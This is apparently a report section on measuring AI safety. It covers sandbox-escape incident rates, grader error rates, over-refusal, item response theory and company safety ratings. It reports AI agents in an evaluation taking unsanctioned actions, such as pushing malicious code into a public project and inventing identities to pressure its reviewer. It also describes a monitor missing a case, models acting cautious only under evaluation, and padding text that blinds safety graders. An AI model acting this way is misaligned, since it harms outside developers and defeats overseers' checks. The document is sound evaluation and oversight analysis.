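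A presence indicator based on what each company believed would have given a perfect score, but trying to reach an outside server from inside the test environment would have exposed the fault in seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company relied largely on a single layer of defence, and says that it now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

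After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found the three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, including one from January 2026 that involved a fourth incident. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts.

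The second rate looks almost 3,000 times better, even though Anthropic had found one more incident. Most of the difference comes from adding other kinds of transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A more useful denominator would be the runs in environments that Anthropic thought were sealed but weren't.

A more thorough search can make the time to detect look worse. In July, the oldest known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. After the August discovery, the figure rose to about seven months because Anthropic had looked harder. A company that never searched its transcripts could report no incidents and no delays. A company that reports incident counts therefore also needs to report which records it examined, what method it used, and how many planted examples that method would find.

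Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. If six runs contain a violation, then by the formula for repeated attack attempts, a random 1% sample would include at least one of them 5.9% of the time, and a 10% sample 47%. Anthropic hasn't said how large its sample was. A reviewer may also misread a transcript that contains a violation. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three main incidents, those that blocked actions live caught them reliably. But one type, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying case because it treated the environment as simulated, based on Mythos 5's reasoning.

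Anthropic might have found the incidents much later without OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He had asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and whether anyone had reviewed the network logs. By his account, the company answered neither question. The answer to the second would have been more useful as a warning, because people can't learn of an incident from logs that nobody reviews.

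### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by its agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. The agents didn't break through a barrier, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code.

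AISI published the number of runs for the two models involved, which makes its figures more useful than a bare count. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They weren't entirely independent, so the evidence that Mythos 5 was worse is weaker than that. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

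AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which would compare well in a table of containment times. But the activity had been going on since July 25, and the alert came on July 28. General security monitoring raised the alert after detecting traffic through a network that people use to hide where they are connecting from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so an agent that misbehaved over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

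A simple inventory would have shown that the monitor was missing. AISI also says that, as models improved, it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access. A record of when staff last approved each such permission, and for which model, would have shown the delay.

A regular drill could have caught much of what went wrong at the three organisations. A harmless program inside a test environment would try something forbidden, such as contacting a server the tester owns, and staff would record whether anything blocked it, whether anyone noticed, and how long it took to stop the run. At Anthropic, the first attempt would have revealed the open connection. At AISI, where connections were allowed, the program would have had to imitate an out-of-scope action, such as posting to a website. At OpenAI, the drill probably wouldn't have found the unknown flaws, but it would have tested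 whether an alert led anyone to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now recommends that companies continually attack their own protections with AI agents, because ordinary changes to a system can open new gaps.

### Whether publishing scores helps attackers

Companies can reasonably object that these indicators are useful to thieves. An intruder who reads that a company takes 11 days to detect a breach knows how long they have to work. Publishing a low security level could also attract attackers who would otherwise have tried another company. RAND accepts that companies hold security information they can't responsibly share, but argues that outsiders need a shared understanding of how much protection a company's measures provide.

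The objection is much weaker for past incidents. An attacker could probably do little with the yearly count that Casar asked for, and OpenAI published a detailed timeline about five weeks after containing its incident. A company could also make performance results less revealing by saying that it met a published standard, such as stopping 90% of simulated thefts within an hour, without saying which thefts it failed to stop.

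For the rest, the usual answer is a confidential audit with public conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work, although it assessed the speed of Anthropic's research rather than its security. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

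In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

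How much trust an audit deserves depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, but readers can't know how many critical reviews would be published uncut under such terms. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms are better because they keep a company from concealing that it removed important details.

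Security audits would need at least that right, and would need to state publicly the threat model, the systems covered, the pass marks and the dates. A narrow scope can leave out the most important evidence even if nothing is redacted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack, but not what the internal team saw in May or the decision on June 27 to let the evaluation continue.

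## How an indicator is validated

An auditor who sees every document unredacted still has to decide whether the numbers measure safety. Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures the property in its name. No single experiment can establish it, because nobody can observe safety directly and compare it with the score. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence, so they check a test in several ways. They ask whether the grading is accurate, whether a repeat gives the same result, and whether the questions cover the right material. They also ask whether the score agrees with other measures of the same property and whether it is distinct from measures of other properties.

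### What a grader's mistakes do to a score

In most automated tests the grader is itself a language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Its hit rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If α is the true success rate of the attacks, correct flags make up TPR × α of all responses and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − α). The success rate a tester should expect to see is therefore

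expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a grader can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected rates are 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. With a true rate of 0.5 and an accuracy of 80%, only one pair of error rates produces each of these results. On the first system the grader's hit rate must be 0.76 and its false-alarm rate 0.16:

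0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.

On the second they must be 0.90 and 0.30:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The grader misses more harm on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. A developer that reports only that its grader is 80% accurate hasn't ruled out a 14-point gap between equally safe systems.

A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by solving for α:

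α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the second. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Dividing by 0.60 makes the margin of error two thirds wider, and any uncertainty about the error rates would widen it further.

False alarms distort results most when attacks rarely work, as with well-defended models. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A system with a true rate of 2% would score about 3.8%, one with a true rate of 0.5% would score about 2.4%, and one that never responded harmfully would still score 2%. The fourfold difference between the first two systems would shrink to a factor of about 1.5.

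To estimate both error rates, people have to label a sample of the responses, including many that the grader passed. If the grader flags 2% of responses, all correctly, and people find no harm in a sample of 300 of the rest, up to 1% of the rest could still be harmful by the rule of three. The true rate of harmful responses could therefore be nearly 3%.

The labelling also has to cover each system separately. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two graders often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely made this kind of error on other models. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has warned that model graders may favour longer responses and models from the same company. A grader built on one developer's model could therefore bias a comparison between that developer's models and its rivals'.

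### Graders under changed style and attack

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four freely available safety graders on 100 responses that people had labelled, half of them as harmful. The best grader, WildGuard, missed 2% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses.

The team then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories. Human labellers judged the stories exactly as harmful as the originals, but several graders did not. The grader that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, missed 36% of harmful responses, up from 12%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, and LLaMA Guard's barely changed.

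By the formula, a system that actually responds harmfully 30% of the time would score 42% with the HarmBench grader if it wrote in the original style and 29% if it told stories. A developer could accidentally lower a model's score this way by changing its tone. Each error rate is based on only 50 responses, so the exact figures are rough, but a rise from 6 missed responses to 18 is hard to attribute to chance.

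Eiras and colleagues also tried to fool the graders by placing harmless text before and after each response. WildGuard then missed all 50 harmful responses and flagged no harmless ones. TPR − FPR is then zero, so the correction fails and every system would score 0%. The HarmBench grader, which had performed badly on stories, missed no more harmful responses than before, but a longer stretch of harmless text at the end of the response raised its miss rate to as much as 94%. Testers can't use a single accuracy figure to choose one grader for all purposes.

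*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against 6,642 human labels of responses to real attacks, which used five methods on four open-weight models. When harmful and harmless responses were equally common, four graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

That result sounds worse than it is. A different grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged every response in the set as harmful before people saw it. The harmless ones had thus already fooled one grader, and the many refusals that StrongREJECT handled correctly weren't in the set. Still, people judged only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms. (The paper attaches the percentages to these counts the wrong way round, but its description of the labels fits the counts.)

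Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from such mistakes. Best-of-N, one of the five, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a grader rates most harmful. Each extra attempt therefore raises the chance of finding a grader error as well as a model failure.

The paper's remedy is to multiply the measured rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This saves work because people need to label only flagged responses. But it removes false alarms without adding back the harmful responses the grader missed. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the grader's precision is 0.83 on the first system and 0.75 on the second. The adjusted rates would be 0.38 and 0.45, which are both too low and still unequal, so a fair comparison also requires the hit rate.

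Another remedy in the paper is ReliableBench, a subset of requests whose responses are easier to grade. Grading improves, but the test may cover less if the excluded requests concern subjects like subtle propaganda, where harm is hard to recognize.

Human labels depend on a definition too. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A tester who counted only working instructions as harmful would label fewer responses that way, and the same grader would then have more false alarms.

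Companies also use model graders to monitor real conversations, and there the reference is often another grader. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both of them miss.

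Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is large when misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and both measured rates matched the true rates, only about 7% of the flags would be correct. That can be fine for a tool that decides which conversations a person reviews first, but using the share of flagged conversations to measure misuse would overstate it more than tenfold.

### Getting the same answer twice

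Even with a perfect grader, scores vary between runs. When failures are rare, the share of prompts that get the same verdict in two runs is high almost regardless of whether the same prompts fail each time, so it is a poor measure of repeatability.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts in each run. If the failures fell on random prompts, the runs would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

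κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two runs agree on 95% of prompts, κ is 0.47, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The same percentage is stronger evidence when chance agreement is lower. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments by outside workers and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. If about 22% of those responses were harmful, as in the whole set, chance agreement would be about 66% and κ about 0.85. The labels are probably more dependable than the graders they were used to test.

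*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with AISI, tested repeatability by sending 500 questions a second time to 16 model services and trying to identify each model from its answers. The services didn't reproduce their answers exactly, but the response patterns were stable enough to match 13 of 14 distinct models to their own earlier responses.

Two models with equal total scores may be unsafe on quite different questions. Of the 8,911 pairs of models in part of the study, 41 were so close on every benchmark that a 40-question test couldn't separate them. The two models in each of these pairs still got different verdicts on a median of 1,052 questions out of about 5,000.

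A repeatable score can still contain systematic error. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that scores may shift when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open-ended. A test that always uses the same order won't reveal the effect of order. The marking rule can also be wrong. Anthropic's engineers describe a test of customer service agents in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the test marked it as a failure.

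### Refusal and over-refusal

Many of the attack studies above treat a refusal as a safe response. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) instead defines what to measure as whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be.

Refusal rate is clearly a poor measure of safety in conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every question on the subject gets a perfect refusal score while leaving people without support or a route to human help. Ryan quotes Anthropic: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." In biology and cybersecurity, the company recommends that models help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that would enable harm. A grader that recorded only "refused" or "complied" could not represent such a partial answer.

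Anthropic advises testers to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside compliance with harmful ones. This advice is sound for models, as it is for filters, although Anthropic has an interest in tests that don't reward refusal because its customers want a helpful model. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones mostly just tends to refuse requests in general, while one that refuses 90% and 5% can distinguish between the two kinds.

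Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. It takes a mean of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The choice of mean can change which model ranks higher. If refusals count for two thirds, an ordinary weighted average gives 67% to a model that refuses everything and 65% to a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones. A weighted harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals, gives the first model zero and the second 64%.

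Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Refusal is a better measure for these harms than for others, because few people would want a partial answer. The limit also excludes bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. The index is a reasonable measure of the harms it includes, but it covers far less than the name "Safety Index" implies.

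Single questions also miss harmful purposes that only a whole conversation reveals. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a widowed relative, where each question looks innocent. Anthropic has another model play the user so that the conversation can adapt, and fails the tested model if it responds badly at any point.

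Testing a model over a whole conversation is closer to real misuse, but it makes the score depend on the conversation's length. If each response has an independent 2% chance of being bad, and one bad response counts as a failure, a model would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. Two such scores are comparable only if the conversations were of similar length.

The best way to get a test's content right is to find out what people really ask. Transluce did this for its August 2026 mental health evaluation, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI systems. It used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for support to make the simulated users more realistic. The evaluation measured 14 behaviours instead of one refusal rate. Newer models responded much better to an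 obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and role play about suicide, which a test of only direct questions would have missed. The users were still simulated, and evaluators without the companies' help would have to guess what real users write.

### Item response theory

If two benchmarks measure the same property, models that do well on one should do well on the other. A raw score is a crude way to check this because it counts every question equally. If every model refuses to help build a bomb, that question adds a point to every score but doesn't help distinguish between the models. Item response theory (IRT), which exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions, estimates how informative each question is.

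In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the probability that a model gives the response a benchmark rewards is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the model's "ability", which means only its tendency to give rewarded responses. The question's difficulty is *b*, and a model with θ = *b* has a 50% chance of passing. The question's discrimination is *a*, which determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 2, a model with θ = 0 passes 12% of the time and one with θ = 2 passes 88% of the time. If *a* is only 0.5, those chances are 38% and 62%, so the result reveals much less about the model. The information that a question provides is

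*a*²*P*(1 − *P*),

which is highest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. At that point, one question with *a* = 2 is worth sixteen with *a* = 0.5.

The researchers gave 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks to as many as 192 models and estimated all these numbers together. Even 192 models is a small group by the standards of human testing, and small groups produce unstable estimates. On AdvBench, the 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half of the models kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%.

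They then took the 134 models with complete results and applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. A single factor, which would correspond to one general property called safety, explained 47% of the variance. Three explained 77%:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
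| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so reporting both adds little to reporting one. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, correlate with them at about −0.7, so models that refuse more harmful requests generally refuse more harmless ones too.

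If a model became more reluctant to answer requests of all kinds, gaining ten points on each of the three refusal benchmarks in the first row and losing ten on OR-Bench-Hard, its unweighted average over all eight benchmarks would rise by 2.5 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

The three factors warrant caution despite the 77% figure. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither falls under refusal strictness. One possible explanation is that the benchmarks also divide by type of grader, as the last column of the table shows. Two benchmarks that count set phrases may agree because the same phrases cause both to misgrade responses. The researchers could test this by rescoring all the responses with a single grader and checking whether the three groups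 remain. They say that the factor names summarize a pattern and aren't necessarily validated constructs, and that they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

Low agreement between benchmarks isn't always a fault. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls validation across benchmarks ill-posed for safety, because the benchmarks target different harms rather than one underlying ability. There is no reason to expect a test of truthfulness and a test of refusal to agree unless someone claims that both measure safety in general. Agreement with a different kind of evidence is stronger validation. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one evaluation also tended to behave better in production.

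### What the shorter tests can do

Once the difficulty of each question is known, a program can choose the next question to suit the model, as some computerized exams do. About ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. The study's claim to cut costs by 97% to 99% is based on this result and applies to those three benchmarks.

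Most of the saving comes from asking fewer questions, and ten random questions save as much as ten selected ones. At 50 questions, random selection did as well as the selection method or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For contextual harm, a fixed test of 25 selected questions had a typical error of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for random ones. The method helps most with very short tests, which a developer might run every few hours during training.

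A short test that ranks models well can still be useless for detecting rare failures. A model that passes all ten questions on a test could still have a failure rate of up to 26%. IRT gives a narrower estimate only by assuming that the new model resembles those in the study, which may not be true of a model with an unusual flaw.

The same assumption is useful in audits. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in the system prompt to be extra cautious because they were under evaluation, sometimes only on certain questions. A check for improbable patterns, with its threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on certain questions, under every wording they tried. The check caught only 35% of the models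 that were cautious on every question, because these look like ordinary strict models. Comparing a model's θ with its earlier value caught 84% of them. All these models were following a simple instruction and had not been trained to avoid detection, so the catch rates could be much lower for models that had been.

None of this validates the benchmarks themselves, because the researchers take the graders' verdicts as given. If a grader consistently mistook politeness for safety, the questions could still discriminate very well, but between polite and impolite models. A ten-question test that reproduces a benchmark's results also reproduces its flaws, and the researchers state that the short test doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

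### Separating safety from general capability

Larger and better-trained models do better on most tests, so a "safety" score may rise simply because the model knows more. To check for this, Ren and colleagues in *Safetywashing* (2024) gave each of many models a capability score, which combined its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and correlated that score with each safety benchmark. Several benchmarks tracked capability closely. For TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong, the correlation was about 0.8. Some tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks correlated much less with capability, and on a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous.

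A correlation of 0.8 means that differences in capability account for 64% of the variance in the safety score. If a new model is two standard deviations more capable than the old one, its safety score should be about 1.6 standard deviations higher without any work on safety. A developer that claims progress from safety training would have to show a larger increase than that.

The correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. A model needs knowledge to answer truthfully, and a user who gets a correct answer about a drug dose is safer whatever made the answer correct. The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would link the two scores even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. Ren and colleagues' evidence is strongest against the claim that a higher score shows progress on safety beyond general progress.

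Later results show that the problem varies by benchmark. AISI's comparison of scientific knowledge with resistance to attack implies a correlation of only about 0.3. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). That would make sense if TruthfulQA mainly measured knowledge, but their eight benchmarks included no direct test of capability, so the study can't confirm it. Artificial Analysis plots its index against its measure of general intelligence, which lets readers look for the relationship themselves.

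A low correlation isn't proof of validity either, because random numbers don't correlate with capability. Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁*r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, the shares of their variance that aren't noise. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the observed correlation would be only 0.54. A sloppy safety benchmark could thus look more distinct from capability than a careful one, so testers should check repeatability first.

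Few benchmark developers have checked much of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure broad or disputed properties that their developers hadn't clearly defined, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A year later, according to Ryan, Anthropic was still advising developers to start with the same basics: define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report the uncertainty.

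## Grades, company ratings and audit levels

A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot will probably rely on somebody else's summary rather than check a grader's error rates itself. A grade summarises how one system behaved in a test. A company rating measures how well a developer manages risk, shares information and governs itself. An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whatever the conclusion is.

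A high mark on one of these measures implies nothing about the others. A developer could release a chatbot with an excellent grade, get a failing rating because it publishes no safety policy, and then undergo a very thorough audit that finds its model weights easy to steal. The first two results resemble those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), where expert reviewers judged the benchmark performance of Alibaba Cloud's models "stronger than expected" but gave the company an F for risk assessment.

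### How AILuminate turns answers into a grade

The most developed grade comes from MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes large AI companies. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how it works. Testers send a chatbot single prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to bad financial advice. A group of language models decides whether each response violates a written standard, and people check a small share of the decisions. The system's score is its percentage of violating responses:

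*S* = 100 × (violating responses) / (all responses).

MLCommons then divides this score by a reference score, *S** = *S* / *S*ᵣ. The reference is the second-best score among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, so at least two such models always get a grade of Good or better.

If the reference score is 2%, a system that violates the standard in at most 1% of responses (half the reference score) gets Very Good. The grade is Good between 1% and 3%, Fair from 3% and Poor from 6%. The top grade, Excellent, requires a rate of 0.1% or less regardless of the reference score.

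A system's grade can drop without any change in the system, because the reference moves. A chatbot with a 2.8% violation rate is Good against a 2% reference, but Fair once the best small models improve and the reference falls to 1%. MLCommons intends this, since it wants expectations to rise with the technology. It also requires companies to state the benchmark version alongside a grade and to call results from retired versions obsolete. A buyer who sees "Good" on two products has to check that both grades come from the same version.

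The overall grade pools the responses from all hazards, so it can hide a serious weakness. For example, a benchmark might have 12 equally large hazard categories with a reference rate of 2% in each. A system that fails on 1% of prompts in eleven categories and 10% in the twelfth has an overall failure rate of 1.75%, which is graded Good. Few buyers would accept that grade if the twelfth category were child sexual exploitation. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and the grade for the twelfth would be Poor.

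Grader errors affect the grades too. MLCommons designed its evaluator to let few harmful responses through, so it raises many false alarms. These pull every system's measured ratio to the reference towards 1. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on grades is substantially reduced because the reference models suffer from the same false alarms, but dividing one inflated rate by another doesn't remove the inflation. Suppose the evaluator catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. A reference with a true rate of 2% would then score 2.88%, and a system with a true rate of 0.5% would score 1.47%. The system's true ratio is 0.25, well inside Very Good, but its measured ratio is 0.51, which is only Good. A system with a true rate of 6.5% should get Poor but would get Fair, because its measured ratio is 2.5.

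They can also make the top grade impossible to achieve. For example, a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 1% would be ten times the limit for Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues say that a system's error band can span several grades.

MLCommons is stricter than most testers about configurations. A company may not advertise a grade for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from the tested ones. If an engineer adds a new system prompt, the company has to present the product as untested.

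### The loss under attack

An AILuminate grade describes how a chatbot handles fairly simple prompts. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted attacks to one model would get a substantially higher rate of violations. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation.

MLCommons therefore drafted a second benchmark, which measures what it calls the Resilience Gap. Testers measure the system's ordinary safety score, then apply publicly known jailbreaks and grade the responses by the same rubric. The gap is the difference between the two scores. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored lower under attack.

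The gap is easy to misuse as a ranking. If one chatbot's violation rate rises from 1% to 11% under attack and another's rises from 20% to 25%, the second has half the gap but is more than twice as likely to give an attacker a harmful response. A model that complied with every request would have a gap of zero. Buyers need both the ordinary score and the score under attack, and the gap is convenient but adds no information to them.

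Buyers can't yet use the grades or the resilience gap from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* to choose a product, because it doesn't name the systems it tested. None of them was graded Excellent, and three were graded Very Good. A small gap, meaning a small drop in safety score under jailbreak attacks, may show only that a developer has blocked known jailbreaks.

### Three ratings of companies

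The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they know. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

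SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, and vague phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments. The median company scored 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

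*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators of disclosure on topics such as training data, computing power and a model's effects after release. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies fell into three groups with averages of 78, 36 and 15.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 |
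|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | Middle group |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | No framework | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | No framework | Middle group |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Bottom group |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | No framework | Middle group |
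| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | No framework | Bottom group |

DeepSeek is in the same transparency group as Anthropic but fails the safety index. The two ratings can differ because a company can disclose a fair amount about its models while doing little to assess their risks.

The ratings also depend on which documents the raters read. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because they assess only written commitments. Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm might come about, while DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. They also credit a company for saying it will do something, regardless of how well it does it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

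Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The institute's reviewers say the new version weakened a commitment to pause development, and one of them thinks this undermined safety frameworks across the industry. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 34% shouldn't be read as an assessment of the current policy.

### How far the raters agree

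The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company got a C because all the reviewers thought it mediocre or because some gave it a B and others a D.

Small differences in the index therefore deserve little weight. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba by 0.01, although Alibaba's letter grade is at least as good in all six domains and better in one, which is possible because the letters round the underlying averages down. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had lowered Z.ai's grade by a single step, say from D to D−, its domain average would have fallen by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01, which could have erased its lead. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's report gives the company's grade as C in the table and C+ in the text.

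Reviewer error could explain the gap of 1.34 between Anthropic and Meta only if the average reviewer were wrong by more than a whole letter grade in every domain.

SaferAI is more open about its reasoning. It published the quotations and arguments behind all 780 scores, so a company that disputes a score can point to the exact passage. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four dimensions, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything. The team discussed the scores until little disagreement remained. This made the scores more consistent, but there is no measure of how often independent raters would have agreed.

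*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the index's first edition, measured how often its two raters agreed. They agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, so they disagreed on about 15 of the 100 indicators for a typical company. Most of these disagreements probably offset each other in the total score, and the team resolved them and let companies object before publishing. Still, I wouldn't put much weight on a lead of three or four points.

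Trends in even a careful index can be misleading. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The addition of new companies doesn't explain the whole drop, because Wan and colleagues list six returning companies whose scores fell by an average of 15.5 points. But the team had also changed many of the indicators, and it had to gather the information itself for six companies that didn't submit a report, including Anthropic. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to take part.

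The same is true of the safety index, where answering the institute's questionnaire is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. xAI had always answered it before but didn't this time, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Other problems also counted against xAI, including the reported use of Grok to create sexual images of minors, so the missing questionnaire can't account for much of the fall.

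### Changing the weights

SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions a weight of 25%. On that basis, Anthropic narrowly beats OpenAI:

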